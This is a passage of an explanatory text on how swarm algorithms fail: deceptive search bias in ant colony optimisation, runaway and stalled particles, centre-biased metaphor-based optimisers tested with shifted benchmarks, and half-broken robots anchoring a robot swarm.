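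Blum and Dorigo (2005), in *Search bias in ant colony optimization*, call such a fall second-order deception. To define it formally, let F(s) be the quality of a solution s, and let p(s | τ) be the chance that an ant builds s when the pheromone values are τ. The expected quality of an ant's solution is then

W(τ) = Σₛ F(s) · p(s | τ)

Second-order deception occurs when features of the algorithm itself make W fall as the run goes on. In the row of links, where F is 1 divided by the cost, W falls from 0.313 to 0.289.

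Blum and Dorigo connect this with unequal competition between pieces. They call an algorithm applied to a particular problem a competition-balanced system if, at every step of building a solution, each piece the ant could add next belongs to the same number of possible complete solutions. The same solution built in a different order counts separately. The travelling salesman problem meets this condition. With four cities, an ant has three choices for its first move, and each leaves two possible ways to finish. The row of links does not meet the condition, because an ant that starts with A can finish in one way and an ant that starts with B in two.

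Lack of balance makes second-order deception possible, but not certain. Blum's tutorial also left open whether a balanced system is always safe.

The problem also occurs outside toy examples. Blum and Sampels (2002) compared two ways of attaching pheromone in a general scheduling problem and found that this choice alone could bias the search towards certain solutions more strongly than the rewards for quality guided it towards good ones. The chance of producing a good schedule could then fall over time.

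Some of the bias exists before the ants have laid any pheromone. *Solution Biases and Pheromone Representation Selection in Ant Colony Optimisation* (Montgomery, 2005) examines problems in which tasks compete for limited resources, and an ant can reach a dead end where it has no resources for the remaining tasks. Sequences of choices that end this way are short, and random construction produces any particular short sequence more often than any particular long one. The ants therefore fail more often than one would expect from the number of dead ends.

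### Bad luck and misleading problems

A single locked-in run can also get worse over time, as the two-branch table shows, but that lock-in depends on chance. If the first ant takes the long branch, the second follows it with probability 0.83. If the first takes the short branch, the second takes the long one with probability only 0.12. Both cases are equally likely, so the second ant's average probability of taking the long branch is 0.47, slightly better than the 0.50 at the start. The average over many runs therefore improves, although some runs go badly. In second-order deception, that average gets worse. Adding ants makes lock-in less likely, but on the row of links it makes the decline more regular.

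First-order deception comes from the problem itself. Suppose an ant has to set four switches, and its score is the number of switches that are off, except that having all four on scores 5, the best possible score. Turning any one switch off gives an average score of 2.5 over all settings of the other three, against 2.125 for leaving it on. Ants that deposit pheromone in proportion to the score will therefore tend to learn to turn everything off, which scores only 4. Their average score still rises from about 2.3 to 4, so a designer who watched only the average would think the search was going well.

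Second-order deception can occur even when the scores are correct. On the row of links, the scores correctly rank BC last, but the ants still move towards it because of how they build solutions and share out pheromone.

### Remedies and their costs

The most common protection against lock-in is a lower bound on pheromone. If the pheromone on a link falls below the minimum, the program resets it to the minimum. Stützle and Hoos built such a bound into MAX–MIN Ant System, which also has an upper bound and lets only the best ant of a round, or the best so far, deposit pheromone.

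Suppose the two-branch example has a lower pheromone bound of 0.02. After a long run of bad luck, the long branch settles at 0.4, and an ant tries the short one about once in 21 rounds. A single success then gives the short branch 63 per cent of the pheromone. However, the bound also keeps the ants from becoming fully reliable, as about 3 per cent still take the long branch even after they have settled on the short one. Small errors add up in long tours. If an ant has a 1 per cent chance of going astray at each of 100 steps, it completes the intended tour only 37 per cent of the time.

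Lower bounds on pheromone do little about second-order deception, because they keep rare pieces available without changing which pieces gain the most pheromone. In the row of links, a low bound would never take effect, because the outer links keep about a quarter of the pheromone.

Rewarding only the best ant works better there. With ten ants, BC receives pheromone in the first round only if all ten choose it, and the chance of that is about one in a million. But Blum warns in a review that such strong selection makes the ants more likely to settle too early on a poor solution, so removing second-order deception this way may increase lock-in.

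Restarts reset all the pheromone to its starting value while the program keeps a copy of the best solution so far. They work well against bad luck: in the two-branch example, the chance that no ant finds the short branch is 36 per cent with one start and about 5 per cent with three separate starts. However, each restart discards what the ants have learned, and all the runs must share the available time. Restarts relieve second-order deception only temporarily, because the same rules produce the same decline again.

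Changing what the pheromone is attached to addresses the cause more directly. In a scheduling program, pheromone can record a job's position in the list, which job comes directly after another, or which of two related jobs comes first. Montgomery distinguishes pheromone that records how an ant represented a solution from pheromone that records the solution itself. If the task is to choose items for a bag, the order of packing doesn't affect the result, so pheromone attached to an item's position in that order describes the chosen set only indirectly.

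The designer could attach pheromone to each of the three complete answers in the row of links, so that a piece would no longer have an advantage from being in several of them. This is impossible in a large problem because there are far too many answers to list. Attaching pheromone to pairs of pieces is a compromise, but the network with 125 links would still need 7,750 values instead of 125.

It is also hard to tell in advance which type of pheromone will work. Montgomery devised a systematic way to choose one and compared the alternatives on six types of problem. The recommended types generally did well, with two main exceptions. In the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that will fit, the best performer was a type that looked unsuitable. In ordering cars on a production line, the results suggested that a very simple type may be better than one meant to capture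 everything that affects the quality of a solution. A designer may therefore have to test several types, which takes time that could have gone into the search.

Another approach changes the update formula to move pheromone values in the direction that raises expected quality. When an ant picks a piece that had probability p, the piece gains in proportion to 1 − p, and the alternatives lose in proportion to their own probabilities. An ant that has started with link A must add B, so p is 1 and B gains nothing from that step, whereas the ordinary rule would give it the full deposit. Blum's review reports that updates of this kind avoid certain types of search bias, but that researchers had not studied them much in practice. Blum's tutorial explains that they also complicate the algorithm, because pheromone values can become negative, which requires a different choice formula, and because it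 becomes harder to add a step that improves the ants' solutions afterwards.

### Does the problem persist?

Proofs that an ant algorithm converges do not rule out a decline. Dorigo and colleagues report such proofs for MAX–MIN Ant System and for another leading version, Ant Colony System. One result is that the ants will eventually find a best solution, since a lower bound gives every solution some chance of appearing. The average solution can still get worse in the meantime. The result also gives little idea of how long the search will take. If a solution requires 100 choices and each has a probability of at least 1 per cent, the lower bound alone guarantees only a 1 in 10²⁰⁰ chance of success on each attempt.

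Blum's review describes a more useful result for problems without constraints, where an ant may combine its choices in any way. In a version of Ant System with a rescaled pheromone update, average quality on these problems provably rises in expectation. This covers the four switches but not the row of links, because the two chosen links have to touch. Many practical problems have constraints too. According to Dorigo and colleagues, Daniel Merkle and Martin Middendorf showed that in idealised ordering problems, the constraints on allowed solutions are enough to bias how ants build them.

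The strongest versions of the algorithm reduce the problem without removing its cause. They reward only the best ants and usually apply local search, which tries small changes to each finished solution and keeps any that help. In the row of links, swapping C for A turns BC into AB at once. But the ants still assemble solutions from shared pieces under constraints, so the pieces can still compete unequally. *Countering the negative search bias of ant colony optimization* (2013) treats the bias as still a problem when ants choose subsets of items. It presents a modified Ant System that did better than the original on problems prone to bias, and adds the same correction to MAX–MIN Ant System for a real-life task. It is much less clear how often the bias does serious harm in practical use.

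A decline is also easy to overlook, because programs normally report the best solution found so far, which cannot get worse even when new solutions do. The user still gets the best early answer, but the rest of the computing time may be largely wasted. Plotting the average quality of each round's solutions would reveal the decline. The danger is greater when a network uses the current pheromone values to route live traffic, because conditions on its links keep changing and a good route saved earlier may no longer be useful.

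## Why do particle swarms and animal-named optimisers mislead their users?

Ant algorithms build answers from separate pieces, such as links between cities. Many engineering problems instead require finding the best values of continuous quantities, such as the length and thickness of a beam. The best-known swarm method for these problems is particle swarm optimisation (PSO). It can fail because its particles fly off to ever greater distances, or because they gather and stop at a point that is not the best answer.

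Researchers have since published hundreds of related methods, many with animal names. Some drift towards the middle of the search space whatever the problem. Common test problems have their solutions in the middle, so these methods get excellent scores on them, but users can learn little from those scores about how the methods will perform on other problems.

### How a particle moves

James Kennedy, a social psychologist, and Russell Eberhart, an electrical engineer, introduced PSO in 1995 after simulating flocks of birds in search of corn. Each particle is a candidate answer with a position and a velocity. The program also stores the best position the particle has visited so far (its personal best) and the best position that any particle in its neighbourhood has found. The standard rule, as Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle (2022) give it in *Exposing the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale,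 firefly, bat, and antlion algorithms*, works on each coordinate separately:

v ← ωv + φ₁a(p − x) + φ₂b(l − x)

x ← x + v

Here x is the particle's position, v its velocity, p its personal best and l the neighbourhood best. The inertia weight ω is the share of the old velocity that the particle keeps. The constants φ₁ and φ₂ set the strength of the two pulls, and a and b are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1.

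Suppose a particle is at 10 with a velocity of 2, its personal best is at 8 and the neighbourhood best is at 4. Let ω be 0.7, φ₁ and φ₂ both 1.5, and both random numbers 0.5. The particle keeps 1.4 of its old velocity, the personal best contributes −1.5 and the neighbourhood best −4.5. The new velocity is −4.6, which takes the particle to 5.4.

The designer also decides which particles count as neighbours. If every particle is a neighbour of every other, the whole swarm responds to a new best position at once. In a ring of 20 particles, each has only two neighbours, so information about a new best position takes ten rounds to reach the opposite side.

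### Particles that fly apart

A calculation with one particle and one coordinate shows how the original method can go wrong. Suppose both best positions are at 0, the particle keeps all its old velocity (ω = 1), and the two pulls have a fixed combined strength of 4.5. The particle starts at rest at position 1.

The pull gives the particle a velocity of 4.5 × (0 − 1) = −4.5, which takes it past the target to −3.5. The pull then adds 4.5 × 3.5 = 15.75, so the velocity becomes 11.25 and the particle lands at 7.75. The next move takes it to −15.875. After t moves its position is 2(−2)ᵗ − (−½)ᵗ, so its distance from the target roughly doubles each time and passes two million after 20 moves. The particle always moves towards the target, but it overshoots so far that it ends each move farther away than it started.

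A combined pull below 4 would not cause this. At 3, for example, the particle repeats the positions 1, −2 and 1 for ever, never settling. In real runs, random numbers vary the pull from move to move, so any growth is less regular. Innocente and Sienz, in *Particle Swarm Optimization with Inertia Weight and Constriction Factor*, confirm that the original formulation does not guarantee convergence.

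Early users dealt with the problem by limiting the velocity. According to Innocente and Sienz, this controls the explosion but does not improve the fine-grained search. In the example above, a speed limit of 2 makes the particle jump between 1 and −1 forever, so it never gets closer to 0. Reducing the inertia weight may not help either. With ω at 0.7 and the pull still at 4.5, the positions run 1, −3.5, 9.1, −23.0, which is even worse.

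Clerc and Kennedy (2002), in *The Particle Swarm*, analysed these trajectories mathematically and proposed a remedy called constriction. It multiplies the whole new velocity, including the pulls, by a factor χ. The documentation of QuantLib, a software library for financial calculations, gives the formula, in which φ is the sum of φ₁ and φ₂:

χ = 2 / |2 − φ − √(φ² − 4φ)|

For a total pull of 4.5, χ is 0.5. The particle then visits 1, −1.25, 0.44, 0.30, −0.44 and 0.18, and its swings die away. *Particle Swarm optimisation* (Clerc, 2004) lists 4.1 as the usual total pull, which gives a χ of 0.73.

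A lone particle with a fixed target can run away like this, so the failure is not emergent in the strict sense. It resembles the early boid that flew into obstacles because its own rules cancelled each other out.

### Stopping on a slope

Constriction makes particles settle, but it does not ensure that they settle on a good answer. Suppose a particle at position 0 is moving at speed 1 towards the best answer, at 10, and its position improves all the way. After each move, its personal best p and the neighbourhood best l both equal its current position x, so neither exerts any pull. Clerc's book *Particle Swarm Optimization* points out that the program then only multiplies the velocity by the inertia coefficient at each step. With a coefficient of 0.7, the remaining moves are 0.7, 0.49, 0.343 and so on, which add up to 2.33. The particle comes to rest less than a quarter of the way to the answer,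 where moving further would still improve its position.

In a widely spread swarm, other particles usually overshoot that point and find a better one. Once the swarm has bunched together and slowed down, the differences p − x and l − x are close to zero for every particle, and so are the steps. This premature convergence is undesirable emergent behaviour. Each particle follows its rule correctly, but the group stops searching because its members have copied one another. As with the ants on two equal branches, their agreement is not evidence that the choice is good. A ring of neighbours delays premature convergence by slowing the copying, but it also slows the search.

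Researchers have modified the method to address this. *Particle Swarm Optimiser Convergence Proof* (van den Bergh and Engelbrecht, 2010) covers a modified PSO and variations with global convergence, meaning they eventually find the best point in the whole search space. As with the ant algorithms, this may take far longer than anyone can wait.

### Answers in the middle of the map

An optimiser could ignore the problem and multiply every coordinate by 0.9 in each round. A particle that started at 100 would be at about 0.5 after 50 rounds. This optimiser would appear to work very well on the "sphere" function, a standard test that adds up the squares of the coordinates and has its lowest value at zero. If the lowest value were at 20 instead, the particle would go straight past it.

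Published optimisers do respond to the problem, but some contain a component that causes centre bias, a tendency to search near the middle of the permitted range whatever the problem. Many test ranges are symmetrical, for example from −100 to 100, so their middle is zero.

Specialists knew about the weakness in the tests well before it became a scandal. *A Prescription of Methodological Guidelines for Comparing Bio-inspired Optimization Algorithms* (2020) says that answers at the centre of the search space are one of the most typical sources of bias, and that shifting the answer is a popular remedy. In 2022 Jakub Kůdela, an optimisation researcher, argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that the problem was systemic. According to his employer, Brno University of Technology, he described seven methods with this error and had found only two earlier cases in which a colleague had pointed it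 out in a specific paper.

Kůdela (2023) later ran a much larger test in *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use*, trying 90 methods on 13 standard functions with 30 coordinates each. Eight of the functions have their answer exactly at zero, and four more have it close by. Each method had 50,000 attempts at a function, and Kůdela averaged its error over 20 runs. Kůdela then moved each function by 10 per cent of its range and repeated the runs. An unbiased method should do about equally well both times, so the ratio of the new error to the old should be close to 1.

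The position of the answer can greatly affect results on the Rastrigin function, which has many valleys. With the answer at zero, the Runge Kutta optimiser reached an error of 0.00000001 or less, while LSHADE, a strong established method, had an error of 10.8. When the answer was moved away from zero, the Runge Kutta optimiser did worse than LSHADE, with an error of 29.9 compared with 11.0.

Kůdela summarised each method by the geometric mean of its 13 ratios, which limits the influence of a single extreme result. The satin bowerbird optimiser, for example, had a ratio of almost 50,000 on one function, but its mean was only 3.95. Kůdela counted a mean above 10 as proof of centre bias, and 47 of the 90 methods exceeded it.

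| Method | Year | Mean ratio of shifted to unshifted error |
|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm optimisation | 1995 | 0.97 |
| Harmony search | 2001 | 1.00 |
| Bat algorithm | 2010 | 1.44 |
| Firefly algorithm | 2011 | 1.18 |
| Grey wolf optimiser | 2014 | 889,000 |
| Moth-flame optimisation | 2015 | 0.17 |
| Ant lion optimiser | 2015 | 1.44 |
| Whale optimisation | 2016 | 1,870 |
| Runge Kutta optimiser | 2021 | 73,600 |
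| Arithmetic optimisation | 2021 | 10 billion |

The earliest biased method in the sample dates from 2012, and most of the recent methods are biased. Animal names are a poor guide to bias, since several animal-named methods pass and some of the worst results come from methods with mathematical names. The paper that introduced the Runge Kutta optimiser even criticised animal metaphors and biased testing.

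The largest of these ratios depend heavily on Kůdela's choice to treat every error below 0.00000001 as equal to that value. The threshold of 10 is also a convention. The bird swarm algorithm fails with 10.9 and moth search passes with 8.4, although their ratios differ little. A method with a high ratio can still be useful. On the shifted Rastrigin function, the biased Runge Kutta optimiser did far better than basic differential evolution, an unbiased method from the 1990s, which had an error of 398.

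*The LLM Proposes, the Benchmark Disposes* (Xu, Zhong and Yu, 2026) applied the shift test to 330 human-designed methods from two software libraries, with smaller problems and 30 runs, and found almost the same overall result. In five dimensions, 149 of the 325 methods with valid results were biased (46 per cent), and in ten dimensions 154 of 324 were (48 per cent). Further tests on lopsided ranges, in which zero is not in the middle, showed that most of the biased methods were drawn to zero itself. The grey wolf optimiser was again biased, but its ratio in five dimensions was only 919, smaller than in Kůdela's test.

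### A failure of the swarm or of the test?

When a swarm gathers at zero and the answer is at zero, it has done what its user wanted. The researchers made the mistake of inferring general ability from test problems that nearly all had their answer at zero. Moving the answers away from zero corrects the test without changing the swarm.

When an engineer later applies the same method to a problem whose answer is not at the centre, the drift towards the centre defeats the purpose. If the drift arises from the way the agents respond to one another, it is undesirable emergent behaviour. Some centre bias has a simpler cause. Xu and colleagues found a program with a bug: it created some members of the population but never gave them values, which left them at zero. Only the group's response to that bug could count as emergent.

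Second-order deception in ant algorithms makes average results get worse during a run. Centre bias is harder to notice, because a biased optimiser's results keep improving on a test problem whose optimum is at the centre, and a plot of them would not reveal anything wrong.

### The wolf pack and its equations

Critics also say that many animal-named methods are old methods under new names. Sörensen (2013), in *Metaheuristics*, compared the practice to a physicist who renames quarks "meat" and electrons "vegetables" and announces a new theory of matter. A metaheuristic is a general scheme for designing search methods that look for good answers without guaranteeing the best one. Sörensen's main example was harmony search, which describes optimisation as jazz improvisation and calls a candidate answer a "harmony" and a set of them a "harmony memory". Dennis Weyland had argued in 2010 that harmony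 search was a special case of an evolution strategy, a technique from 1973.

Sörensen blamed the field's standards as well as its authors. Journals rewarded papers for beating earlier results on standard tests and showed little interest in why a method worked. Researchers had tried many elaborate methods for designing water distribution networks on three or four very small examples. Sörensen and a colleague found that none of them outperformed a simple procedure that can be described in one paragraph.

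Camacho-Villalón and colleagues examined six popular methods piece by piece and concluded that none contained a new idea. The grey wolf optimiser, which had 8,468 citations by June 2022, shows what they mean. For each coordinate, a wolf at position x computes one point from each of the three best wolves, whose positions are b₁, b₂ and b₃, and moves to the average:

yₖ = bₖ − A·|C·bₖ − x|

x ← (y₁ + y₂ + y₃) / 3

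The program draws A and C at random for each leader. C lies between 0 and 2, while the range of A shrinks from ±2 to 0 during the run. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues compare this method with Standard PSO 2011, a version of particle swarm optimisation that also averages three points.

| Wolf story | What the program computes | Counterpart in Standard PSO 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, beta and delta wolves lead the hunt | The three best positions guide all the others | Each particle uses its own position, its personal best and its neighbourhood best |
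| The pack encircles its prey | The average of three points becomes the new position | The average of three points becomes the centre of a sphere, from which the program draws a random point |
| Wolves search for prey, then attack | The range of A shrinks during the run | The old velocity keeps particles exploring |

The wolf story fits the equations poorly. According to the original paper, beta and delta wolves only occasionally join a hunt, but in the program they always help to lead it. The program models two of the seven hunting steps the paper lists, and adds a search for other prey that is not among them. Boids at least kept a rough version of how birds respond to their neighbours. The wolf program's designers found that their first version, without A, tended to get stuck, so they added a random disturbance that had little to do with wolves.

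Yet the two methods behave very differently in the shift test because of the term C·bₖ. PSO uses only differences between positions, so moving the whole problem 20 units to the right moves the whole search by the same amount. The grey wolf optimiser multiplies a position by a random number, so its step size depends on the distance from zero. Suppose the whole pack is at 100 and A ranges from −1 to 1. Each computed point then lies 25 units from the pack on average. If the pack is at 0.01, the average distance is 0.0025, and at zero the pack does not move at all. The wolves can therefore search finely around an answer at zero long before they could do so anywhere else.

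The search also drifts towards zero, because its steps are percentages of the distance from zero, and equal percentage rises and falls do not cancel out. A rise of 50 per cent followed by a fall of 50 per cent leaves 75 per cent of the original distance. Xu and colleagues also connect the attraction to zero with multiplications of this kind. So the claim that the grey wolf optimiser "is PSO" holds for its general design, but it overlooks a small difference with large effects, which is both the most distinctive part of the method and the worst.

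### Replies from the defenders

Camacho-Villalón and colleagues say that inventors misunderstand the no-free-lunch theorems when they cite them, as they often do, to justify new methods. The theorems show that no search method beats any other on average over all possible problems. Inventors infer that there should always be room for another method, but the result applies equally to blind guessing, and it gives no reason to expect that a method based on wolves or whales will suit the problems people actually have. An inventor would have to identify a kind of problem on which the method does well and explain why.

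Zong Woo Geem, the creator of harmony search, replied to Weyland that he had not found the evolution strategy in a search of Wikipedia. Sörensen observes that Geem admitted being unfamiliar with the earlier work but did not answer the mathematical point. The criticism had little effect on the method's popularity. A search for "harmony search" returned over 500 results in 2010 and almost 3,000 in 2012.

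A better defence is that a method can be useful without being new. The shift test gives this some support, because harmony search passes it, as do four of the six methods that Camacho-Villalón and colleagues examined (moth-flame, firefly, bat and ant lion). Lack of novelty and centre bias are separate faults, and neither is evidence of the other. But passing the test rules out only centre bias. Users would still need a reason to prefer the renamed method to the older one, which researchers have studied for longer and describe in ordinary terms.

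The critics also accept that metaphors have sometimes helped. Sörensen credits evolutionary algorithms, ant colony optimisation and simulated annealing, which imitates the slow cooling of metal, with adding new ideas. Dorigo and Stützle are leading developers of ant colony optimisation. They object to later authors presenting a colourful story in place of an explanation, and probably not to animal metaphors in themselves.

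It can also be hard to tell whether two methods are the same. *A survey on pioneering metaheuristic algorithms between 2019 and 2024* (2025) pairs many recent methods with older ones, such as Harris hawk optimisation with the grey wolf optimiser, because both involve social interaction and hunting. This compares the stories behind the methods, but methods with similar stories may have quite different equations. *Framework for identifying the equivalence between Nature-Inspired Metaheuristics* (2026) is a more systematic attempt to identify equivalent methods.

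### Journal rules and automatic design

In an open letter, *Metaphor-based metaheuristics, a call for action*, Aranha, Camacho Villalón and colleagues (2021) asked journal editors to reject new metaphor-based methods unless the researchers proposing them use standard terminology, show that the method brings something useful and new, give a scientific reason for the metaphor, and compare the method fairly with the best existing ones. The *Journal of Heuristics*, *Swarm Intelligence* and an ACM journal on evolutionary learning already had similar policies.

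*Beyond metaphors* (Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo, 2026) reports that more than 90 researchers signed the letter but that it did not reverse the trend. The paper puts the number of published metaphor-based methods at over 500. Authors can avoid a strict journal by submitting to a less strict one. The letter describes attempts to publish in journals about the metaphor's subject, such as bats, where reviewers may know very little about optimisation.

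The 2026 article recommends that researchers largely give up designing such methods by hand. Instead, a program would assemble and test many combinations of known components, or a large language model would write new optimisers. This removes the animal metaphor, but the program still has to choose between designs, usually by their scores on test problems. A flawed test could therefore lead it to select a poor design, as has happened with human designers.

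Xu and colleagues tested 329 published optimisers written by language models. In five dimensions, only 6 of the 312 they could test in the standard way (1.9 per cent) were biased. This does not show that language models are better designers than people, because most of these optimisers had won automated searches, whereas the human-designed ones were library versions with default settings. Those searches had also mostly used test problems with answers away from the centre.

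They then ran 40 automated searches of their own, and in each one a language model wrote 200 candidate optimisers. Half the searches used training problems with answers at or near the centre, and the other half used problems with answers at random places. Biased code reached the top of the ranking in six of the 20 centred searches and three of the 20 shifted ones. It survived to the end in five of those six centred searches and in none of the three shifted ones. These numbers are small, and in the planned comparison of the final optimisers, the difference was not statistically significant after correction for testing in both five and ten dimensions (p = 0.094).

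One of the remaining biased optimisers was a particle swarm with a speed limit, the traditional protection against runaway particles. The search range ran from −5 to 5 and the limit was 5, so a particle at the edge that moved inwards at full speed landed exactly on zero. This biased the swarm towards the centre. When Xu and colleagues lowered the limit to 4.7, the shift ratio fell from 986 to 1.7, with no detectable loss on shifted problems.

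Removing every reference to the centre would be a mistake, however. Another survivor used CMA-ES, a method that samples around a moving central point, and began its search in the middle of the range. Starting it at a random point instead lowered its score on shifted problems from 0.50 to 0.23, where 1 is best. The middle is a sensible place to start when the answer could be anywhere, as long as the search can move away from it.

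## Why can one half-broken robot hold back a whole swarm?

Unlike particles in an optimiser, robots can break down. In a partial failure, a robot loses some of its functions but may keep influencing its neighbours through those that still work. In one well-studied swarm, a robot that had stopped working completely barely delayed the rest, but one that could still signal and not move delayed them by several minutes. Two such robots sometimes stopped the swarm permanently.

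### Ten robots and a beacon

The evidence comes from *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, in which Bjerknes and Winfield used ten small wheeled robots called e-pucks. The robots had to travel as a group to an infra-red beacon. Each could sense whether the beacon's light was reaching it, but not the beacon's direction or distance, so no robot could find the way alone.

Every robot followed the same three local rules:

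1. Avoidance: turn away from any robot or obstacle that comes too close.
2. Cohesion: after 2.5 seconds without having to avoid anything, turn towards the estimated centre of the robots nearby.
3. Light: when the beacon's light is visible, start avoiding others at a slightly greater distance.

The robots located one another by infra-red too. Each flashed 80 times a second, and its neighbours estimated the centre of the group from which of their eight sensors picked up flashes. Their bodies also blocked the beacon's light, so robots at the front were lit and those behind them were in shadow. (An e-puck's body is transparent, so the experimenters had to fit each one with an opaque skirt.)

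The light rule makes the group move. When a lit robot and a shaded one behind it come close, the lit one turns away first because its avoidance distance is larger. Since its neighbours are mostly behind it, turning away tends to take it towards the beacon. The cohesion rule then makes the others follow. The swarm moves forward at about 12 centimetres a minute, although no rule uses the direction of the beacon.

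A lone robot cannot travel this way because it has no neighbours to back away from. In the experiments, Bjerknes and Winfield found by trial that at least five robots had to be working. Very small groups probably fail because their robots seldom keep one another in shadow for long.

### Dead robots and stuck robots

The experimenters then made robots fail on purpose. A robot that lost all power stopped moving and flashing, so the others steered round it. A robot that lost only its motors stopped moving but kept flashing. The cohesion rule relies on those flashes, so working robots still counted it as a member of the group, and it pulled their estimates of the centre backwards. Whenever the working robots had gone 2.5 seconds without avoiding anything, they turned partly back towards it. Bjerknes and Winfield say such a robot "anchors" the swarm. If only one motor fails, the robot spins on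 the spot, which has the same effect.

They measured the time from the failure until the last robot in the moving swarm got clear of the failed one. The baseline is the time the swarm would need to leave a robot behind if the failure did not slow the swarm. They ran each case ten times.

| Failure | Mean time to get clear (seconds) | Standard deviation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no delay | 328 | 174 |
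| One dead robot | 387 | 132 |
| Two dead robots | 453 | 172 |
| One robot with failed motors | 879 | 417 |
| Two robots with failed motors | 1,279 | Not given; the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

One dead robot added 59 seconds on average, but times varied so much from run to run that chance could explain the difference. One robot with failed motors added 551 seconds, far too much for chance to explain.

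The averages also leave out some of the damage. In one run with a single motor failure, the swarm got away after about 700 seconds but left behind a healthy robot, which kept circling the stuck one. With two motor failures, the swarm broke down completely in four of the ten runs. In the other six, up to three healthy robots stayed behind. Losing three would leave five robots travelling, the smallest number that can travel at all.

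The broken motor is an ordinary fault, but the anchoring is undesirable emergent behaviour, because healthy robots cause it by correctly following a rule that keeps them together. A failure of a robot's infra-red sensors did much less harm. It slowed the swarm, but every robot still reached the beacon.

### Why a larger swarm is less reliable

Bjerknes and Winfield built a mathematical model and found that adding robots to guard against failures makes matters worse once a swarm exceeds a fairly small size.

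They started with a standard formula for systems that need at least k of their N parts. Let M be the mean time before a robot fails and t the time that has passed. If robots fail independently and at a constant rate, each is still working with probability r = e^(−t/M). The chance that at least k are working is

R = Σᵢ₌ₖᴺ C(N, i) · rⁱ · (1 − r)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N. For M they used eight hours, a figure from Carlson and Murphy, who had tracked the failures of 13 robots from three manufacturers over two years. With ten robots, of which five must work, the formula gives a reliability of 99.5 per cent after 100 minutes and 71 per cent after 300.

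This version ignores anchoring, because it assumes that a failed robot does nothing. To include anchoring, they estimated how the time needed to get clear depends on the size of the swarm. Their earlier measurements had shown that speed falls as the square root of the number of robots:

v = C / √N

The diameter of a roughly circular swarm grows as the square root of the number of robots, because the area grows in proportion to the number:

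d = D√N

C and D are constants for a given swarm. A robot may fail anywhere between the front and the back, so on average the swarm has to move half its diameter to leave it behind. The time this takes is

T = (d / 2) / v = (D / 2C) · N

A swarm with four times as many robots is twice as wide and moves at half the speed, so it takes four times as long to get clear. In the trials with one motor failure, ten robots took 879 seconds, which gives a constant of 87.9 seconds per robot.

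The model's last input is the share of failed robots that a swarm can tolerate. Ten robots always got away from one stuck robot, but not always from two, so Bjerknes and Winfield set the limit at 10 per cent. The table shows the model's results with this limit for three swarm sizes.

| Robots | Time to get clear | Chance that a given robot fails in that time | Average number of failures | Failures tolerated | Reliability |
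|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 3% | 0.3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 11% | 4.6 | 4 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 2 hours 27 minutes | 26% | 26 | 10 | 0.00005 |

A larger swarm has more robots that can fail and takes longer to get clear of them. The number of failures therefore grows roughly as the square of the swarm's size, but the number it can tolerate grows only in proportion to its size. At about 35 robots, the average number of failures overtakes the number the swarm can tolerate. Above that size, robots fail faster than the swarm can leave them behind, and it eventually stops.

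Robots that fail less often allow a larger swarm before this happens, but they do not prevent it. Raising the mean time to failure from eight hours to 24 increases the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 from about 20 robots to about 70.

### How far the result reaches

All the physical trials used one task and ten robots, so the figures for 40 and 100 robots are extrapolations. These figures depend heavily on the 10 per cent tolerance. If a swarm of 40 could cope with 20 per cent of its robots failing, the same formula would give a reliability of 0.97 instead of 0.51. With the same 20 per cent tolerance, a swarm of 100 would still have a reliability below 0.1, so the downward trend is more trustworthy than any single figure.

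Other simplifications bias the model's estimate of reliability in opposite directions. The model treats every failure as a motor failure, the worst kind, which makes the swarm look less reliable than it is. It also assumes that escaping from several stuck robots takes no longer than escaping from one, which makes the swarm look more reliable, since escaping from two took much longer in the trials. Nobody had measured how often e-pucks break down. Bjerknes and Winfield suspected that it was more often than once every eight hours, because of a poorly designed battery connector.

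Simulations by a separate group, Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka, support the trend. *Pausing Makes Perfect* modelled swarms whose robots try to keep a set distance from one another. A swarm of 25 robots could slowly escape even when a fifth of them were stuck, but one stuck robot was enough to disrupt a swarm of 55. However, all the swarms started in the same small area, so the larger ones were also denser, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of density.

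The effect also depends on the type of task. Bjerknes and Winfield's argument covers only teamwork, which needs several robots to interact, and not parallel work, which any one robot could do alone. O'Keeffe (2025), in *Anticipating Degradation*, found results that fit this distinction in simulations of robots fetching items from the far side of an arena. When the arena was open and each of the ten robots knew its own position, the healthy robots collected a median of 11 items each when six of the ten had failing motors, compared with 10 when no robot was faulty.

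In another version of the task, robots had to pass through corridors and could work out their position only through a chain of neighbours reaching back to the base. In a swarm of ten, the healthy robots collected four items each when nothing was wrong, but none when two robots had failing motors. In a swarm of 20, the healthy robots collected five each, whether or not four of the robots had failing motors. The extra robots helped, probably because they offered other ways to complete the chain. Adding robots therefore makes a swarm more fragile when each healthy robot is drawn towards the failed ones, but not in every case.

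### Did robustness come free?

Bjerknes and Winfield argued against the common belief that having many identical robots and no controller makes a swarm robust by default. Winfield had earlier defended a version of this view in *Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005), a study of a related swarm that kept together by radio and surrounded a beacon, as future robots might surround an oil spill. Winfield and Nembrini used a standard engineering method called failure mode and effect analysis to assess how six kinds of robot failure would affect each of five things the swarm had to do. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had a minor effect and six were serious. They concluded that a swarm's fault tolerance "comes for free".

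Winfield and Nembrini's own analysis gave reasons for doubt. In all six serious combinations, the swarm has to move while one robot stands still but stays in contact with the others. Total breakdown, the worst failure for the robot, was the least serious for the swarm. Counting combinations also treats all failures as equally likely, but Winfield and Nembrini thought the motors were probably the least reliable part of the robot.

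They also tried a formula in which a swarm fails if even one robot's motors fail, with probability p₁ for each robot, or if every robot breaks down completely, with probability p₆ for each:

R = (1 − p₁)ᴺ − p₆ᴺ

With p₁ at 0.001 and p₆ at 0.1, the most reliable swarm has only three or four robots, and reliability falls to 0.90 at 100 robots. Winfield and Nembrini attached a "health warning" to this result. The assumption that one stuck robot always defeats the swarm is too harsh, since ten e-pucks in later trials escaped from a stuck robot every time. But the formula had already shown that reliability could fall as a swarm grows. The later trials measured the effect of stuck robots, where the earlier paper had mostly relied on reasoning.

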